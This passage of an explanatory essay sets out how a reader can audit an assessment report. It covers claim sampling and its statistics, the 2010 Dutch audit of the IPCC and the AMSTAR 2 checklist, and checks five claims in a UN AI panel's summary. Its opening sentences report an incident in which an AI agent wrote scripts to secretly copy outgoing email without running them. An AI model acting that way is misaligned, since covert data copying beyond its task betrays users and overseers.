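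An eight-week review like the IPCC's would have delayed the brief until mid-November, and the record would still have been incomplete. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another event, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. With a ten-day review by a few outside specialists, the brief would have been delayed only until 1 October, but it would have missed the gathering in New York.

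The panel could respond even faster without giving up review. Within days of an event, it could mark the affected findings on its website as "under review", which requires no judgement about the cause. A reviewed brief could follow once investigators had reported, and the next full report could revise the findings. Each version would need a date and a list of changes, because readers easily lose track of versions. For example, in November the Hindustan Times described the September brief as the panel's first report.

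## Checking a finished assessment

A reader with no special knowledge of AI can check a published report for mistakes in about two working days, without waiting for the assessment body to find them.

### Six steps

1. Compare the title with the scope. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls its report an assessment of the "opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence", but deals mainly with general-purpose systems and leaves out military uses. A short title is no fault in itself. It becomes a problem if the conclusions also go beyond the scope.
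2. Look for a stated method. Authors should explain how they searched for evidence, what they excluded and how they settled disagreements. The UN panel's report has no chapter on methods.
3. Draw a random sample of claims. Number every factual claim and let a computer choose 30, because people who choose for themselves tend to pick the suspicious ones. Decide beforehand what will count as unsupported.
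4. Trace each claim to its source. Open the cited work, find the passage, and compare the number, unit, place, date and hedges. A claim without a source is untraceable, which doesn't make it false.
5. Compare the summary's wording with the body's. Phrases such as "in laboratory tests" easily get lost when authors shorten a text.
6. See whether the errors lean one way. If honest mistakes are equally likely to exaggerate and to understate, six mistakes will all point the same way only once in 32 times (2 × 0.5⁶). Three will do so once in four times, which is weak evidence of a slant.

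### What 30 claims can show

Suppose a reader checks 30 claims and finds two that their sources don't support. The error rate in the sample is 6.7%, but the 95% interval for the whole report runs from about 0.8% to 22%. If the true rate were 0.8%, a sample of 30 would contain two or more unsupported claims only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 22%, the sample would contain two or fewer equally rarely. The reader therefore can't tell a careful report from one in which a fifth of the claims are unsupported. Finding 20 unsupported claims in 300 would give the same error rate with a narrower interval, about 4% to 10%.

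A sample without errors also gives only limited reassurance. If one claim in ten were unsupported, a random sample of 30 would still have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of containing no errors, so the error rate could still be about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% would require checking 300 claims and finding no errors. At 20 minutes per claim, this would take 100 hours instead of ten. For a short summary, it is better to check every claim, which removes the sampling error.

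Checking even a very large sample of a report's claims can't reveal biased selection, because the sample contains only claims that the report includes. Suppose 20 good studies of AI and employment found job losses and 20 found none. If the report cites only the 20 that found losses, and describes them correctly, every claim will pass the check. To notice the missing studies, a reader needs to compare the report with another source, such as an independent review of the same question. A summary can be compared with the full report.

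### The Dutch audit of 2010

In January 2010, after the glacier error and the mistake about Dutch land below sea level became public, the Dutch parliament called for an investigation. The environment minister gave the task to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL). The agency was an awkward choice because it had supplied the IPCC with the incorrect text about the Netherlands. To guard against prejudice, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences supervised the work.

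PBL's *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) covers the eight regional chapters of the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts. The analysts couldn't check every sentence, so they started from a table in the IPCC's highest-level summary, which lists 32 projected impacts, four for each region. They traced each statement through the longer summaries and the chapter to its references, and sometimes consulted the cited studies. They also asked the IPCC's authors to comment and invited Dutch experts to report errors on a website. Two of the 40 submissions qualified for the report.

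The analysts weren't specialists in climate impacts and didn't reassess the science. They checked whether the summary followed from the evidence beneath it, as any outside reader can. They sorted the problems into two kinds of error and seven kinds of critical comment. The AI examples in this table are invented:

| Problem | Equivalent in an AI assessment |
|---|---|
| Error: inaccurate statement | Giving a doubling time in weeks instead of months |
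| Error: inaccurate reference | Citing the wrong paper by the right author |
| Comment: weak attribution | Blaming AI for layoffs that may have other causes |
| Comment: weak generalisation | Applying a result about programmers to all office workers |
| Comment: unexplained expert judgement | Calling a risk "severe" without giving the reasoning |
| Comment: inconsistent messages | Writing "may" in the chapter and "will" in the summary |
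| Comment: untraceable reference | Citing a document that nobody can find |
| Comment: unnecessary grey literature | Citing only a company's blog when a good journal article exists |
| Comment: no chance of review | Adding unrelated new findings after the last review |

PBL found one error in the 32 statements and rated it minor. The IPCC had projected that climate change would expose 75 to 250 million people in Africa to increased water stress by 2020. This range came from adding up the ranges for parts of the continent, which made it too wide. The original study's author recalculated it as 90 to 220 million.

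The analysts made critical comments, three of them major, on another seven statements whose information they couldn't adequately trace to the chapters or references. In two cases, the IPCC's authors had extended local findings to a whole region without enough justification. The analysts also had the impression that authors had never fully followed the IPCC's instruction to keep traceable accounts of their judgements. *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013), which develops the audit into a general method, lists insufficiently transparent expert judgements among the most common weaknesses.

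Elsewhere in the volume, the analysts found six more inaccurate statements and four wrong references. In the worst mistake, the chapter projected that the productivity of anchovy fishing off the west coast of Africa could fall by 50–60%, but the cited research had projected that decline for extreme wind and turbulence. This mistake didn't appear in the summaries.

PBL concluded that the 32 statements were well founded overall and contained no significant errors. Because its analysts checked all 32, their result for the table has no sampling error. But the result doesn't extend to the rest of the assessment, which has almost 3,000 pages.

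### Accurate statements, selected one way

The audit's criticism of which findings the table included was more serious. The table listed African crops whose yields would probably fall, but none whose yields would probably rise. The chapter on Australia and New Zealand described six key risks and four key benefits, but only one benefit appeared in the table.

The summaries often left out other causes as well. One study projected that 1.5 to 2 billion more people would live in water-stressed areas by 2025 even without climate change, mainly because of population growth. That was far more than climate change would add, but the summary omitted this projection. Some statements also gave only the top of a range, such as a loss of "up to 60%" of species in parts of Europe's mountains.

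Martin Parry, who had co-chaired the volume, told the analysts that most impacts were negative because people have adapted their activities to the present climate. He added that they can often take advantage of positive impacts without help from policy, whereas governments have experience in protecting people from harm. This is a good reason to emphasise losses, but a ministry planning a country's food supply also needs to know which crops will do better.

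PBL considered an emphasis on risk appropriate, even necessary, but thought the IPCC should have explained it. Governments, including the Dutch one, had implicitly approved the approach. PBL recommended that the next assessment have one section covering the full range of impacts, as well as benefits and the role of other causes, and another on the most important harms, including the worst case.

In a press release on 5 July, the IPCC (2010) welcomed the audit as confirmation of its core conclusions. It promised to consider the recommendations carefully, together with the InterAcademy Council's review. It also posted corrections.

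This press release shows how a summary can change an audit's wording. The auditors had called the statements well founded "overall", but the IPCC wrote that "all 32" were. The IPCC mentioned only "a small number of minor errors", although the auditors had rated the anchovy mistake as major. It didn't mention the seven criticised statements or the emphasis on negative impacts.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thought even PBL's own press release was too mild, and in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes* (Pielke, 2010) he described the full audit as "considerably more hard-hitting". But the release did mention the emphasis on negative impacts and the need for better quality control.

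### What medical checklists add

The Dutch auditors developed their categories during the work, but medical researchers have a ready-made checklist for systematic reviews. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) has 16 questions for checking reviews of randomised and non-randomised studies of healthcare. Seven concern faults that can seriously undermine a review. They cover the protocol, search, exclusions, appraisal and synthesis, and whether the reviewers investigated publication bias and allowed for weak studies when interpreting the results. Other questions cover who paid for the studies and whether the reviewers had conflicts of interest.

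According to AMSTAR's website, appraisers shouldn't combine the answers into an overall score. A review that satisfies 15 of the 16 questions would score 94%, but if the remaining fault is an inadequate search, confidence in the review is still low. Two or more such critical faults make confidence critically low. The question on conflicts of interest is easier to satisfy. Under AMSTAR's published wording, reviewers pass if they describe their funding and how they managed any conflicts, so a pass doesn't prove that they managed them well.

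Most of these questions would also work for AI. The one about funding is especially useful because companies produce much of the evidence about their own systems. Questions about randomisation and statistical pooling would rarely apply. The checklist has already been adapted for Nordic nutrition reviews. That version, *AMSTAR2-NNR*, has six critical questions and its own rating rules.

The UN panel never claimed that its report was a systematic review, so readers would learn little from a critically low rating. The checklist is more useful for judging reviews that the panel cites.

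A whole assessment is better checked against the four principles that Christl Donnelly and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018: a synthesis of evidence for policy should be inclusive, rigorous, transparent and accessible. An inclusive synthesis involves policymakers and draws on many kinds of evidence and expertise. A rigorous one uses the most comprehensive body of evidence feasible, minimises bias and gets independent review. A transparent one describes the methods, disagreements, uncertainties and interests. An accessible one is written in plain language and published in time, free of charge.

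All four principles apply to AI, but there is no set threshold for meeting them, and they can conflict, for example when a deadline leaves little time for independent review.

Language can also limit who can check a report. In early July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered its executive summary in the UN's six official languages, but the full report only in English and French. Someone who read only Arabic could read the panel's conclusions but couldn't compare them with the full report.

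### Five claims in the UN panel's summary

The executive summary of the UN panel's report has no reference numbers, so readers have to find the matching passage in the body before they can identify a source. This table follows five claims that way, using the Dutch categories:

| Executive summary | Body of the report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new" | Roughly 60% of US employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940 | Inaccurate statement |
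| Agentic AI in self-driving labs increased the speed of materials discovery more than tenfold | Self-driving labs had more than tenfold higher data throughput | Inconsistent messages |
| The US has 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15% | The same shares, for the 500 largest known clusters in 2025 | Consistent |
| Over a billion people use conversational AI weekly | ChatGPT is approaching a billion weekly users, and others report hundreds of millions; no comparable total exists | Unexplained expert judgement |
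| Governance instruments are concentrated "among a few corporations" | They are concentrated "at the corporate level" | Inconsistent messages |

For the claim about jobs, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites an article by David Autor and colleagues on new work from 1940 to 2018. The article's title confirms the starting year given in the body of the report. Omitting the country matters more than getting the year wrong, because the panel warns that evidence from rich economies may not apply to most of the world's workers.

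The laboratory claim comes from an article on "data intensification" in the search for new materials. Collecting ten times as much data doesn't make discovery ten times faster if researchers still need months to interpret the results or test a promising material.

The figures on computing power come from a workshop paper, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The summary leaves out the word "known", which matters little unless there are large secret clusters.

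The figure of a billion users is plausible, but the panel doesn't explain how it reached that number. Adding up users of different services would double-count anyone who uses two of them. The cited source is a communication OpenAI issued with a $110 billion funding round, when it had an obvious interest in reporting a large number. The reference has no web address, which makes it harder to check.

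The two phrases about governance mean different things. If thousands of companies each wrote their own code of ethics, governance instruments would be concentrated at the corporate level but not among a few corporations.

The panel also writes in the summary that AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins and that over 3 million researchers use these predictions, but neither figure appears in the body.

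These claims aren't a random sample, so they can't give an error rate for the summary. The comparison tests how closely the summary follows the body, not whether the cited articles support the body. The mismatches also don't prove a slant, because the summary makes the laboratory result sound stronger but is more cautious about software that screens research papers. The panel writes in the summary that AI "may have reduced" screening workloads in some settings, but in the body that it "can cut" them.

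### What duplicate references can tell a reader

The panel's reference list includes some sources twice. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is numbers 10 and 21, the article on self-driving laboratories is 115 and 178, and an article on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users, is 130 and 131.

Duplicates like these often arise when someone merges several writers' reference lists without checking the result. They make the evidence look broader than it is, because a reader may take two reference numbers for two independent sources. In its discussion of sycophancy, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites reference 130 for one statement and, two sentences later, reference 131 for another, although both statements depend on the same research.

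A duplicate reference can't show that a claim is false, since the article supports the claim equally well under either number. It also isn't evidence that a language model wrote the text. An invented reference would be a much more serious sign, but a reader can only detect one by looking up the work and finding that it doesn't exist.
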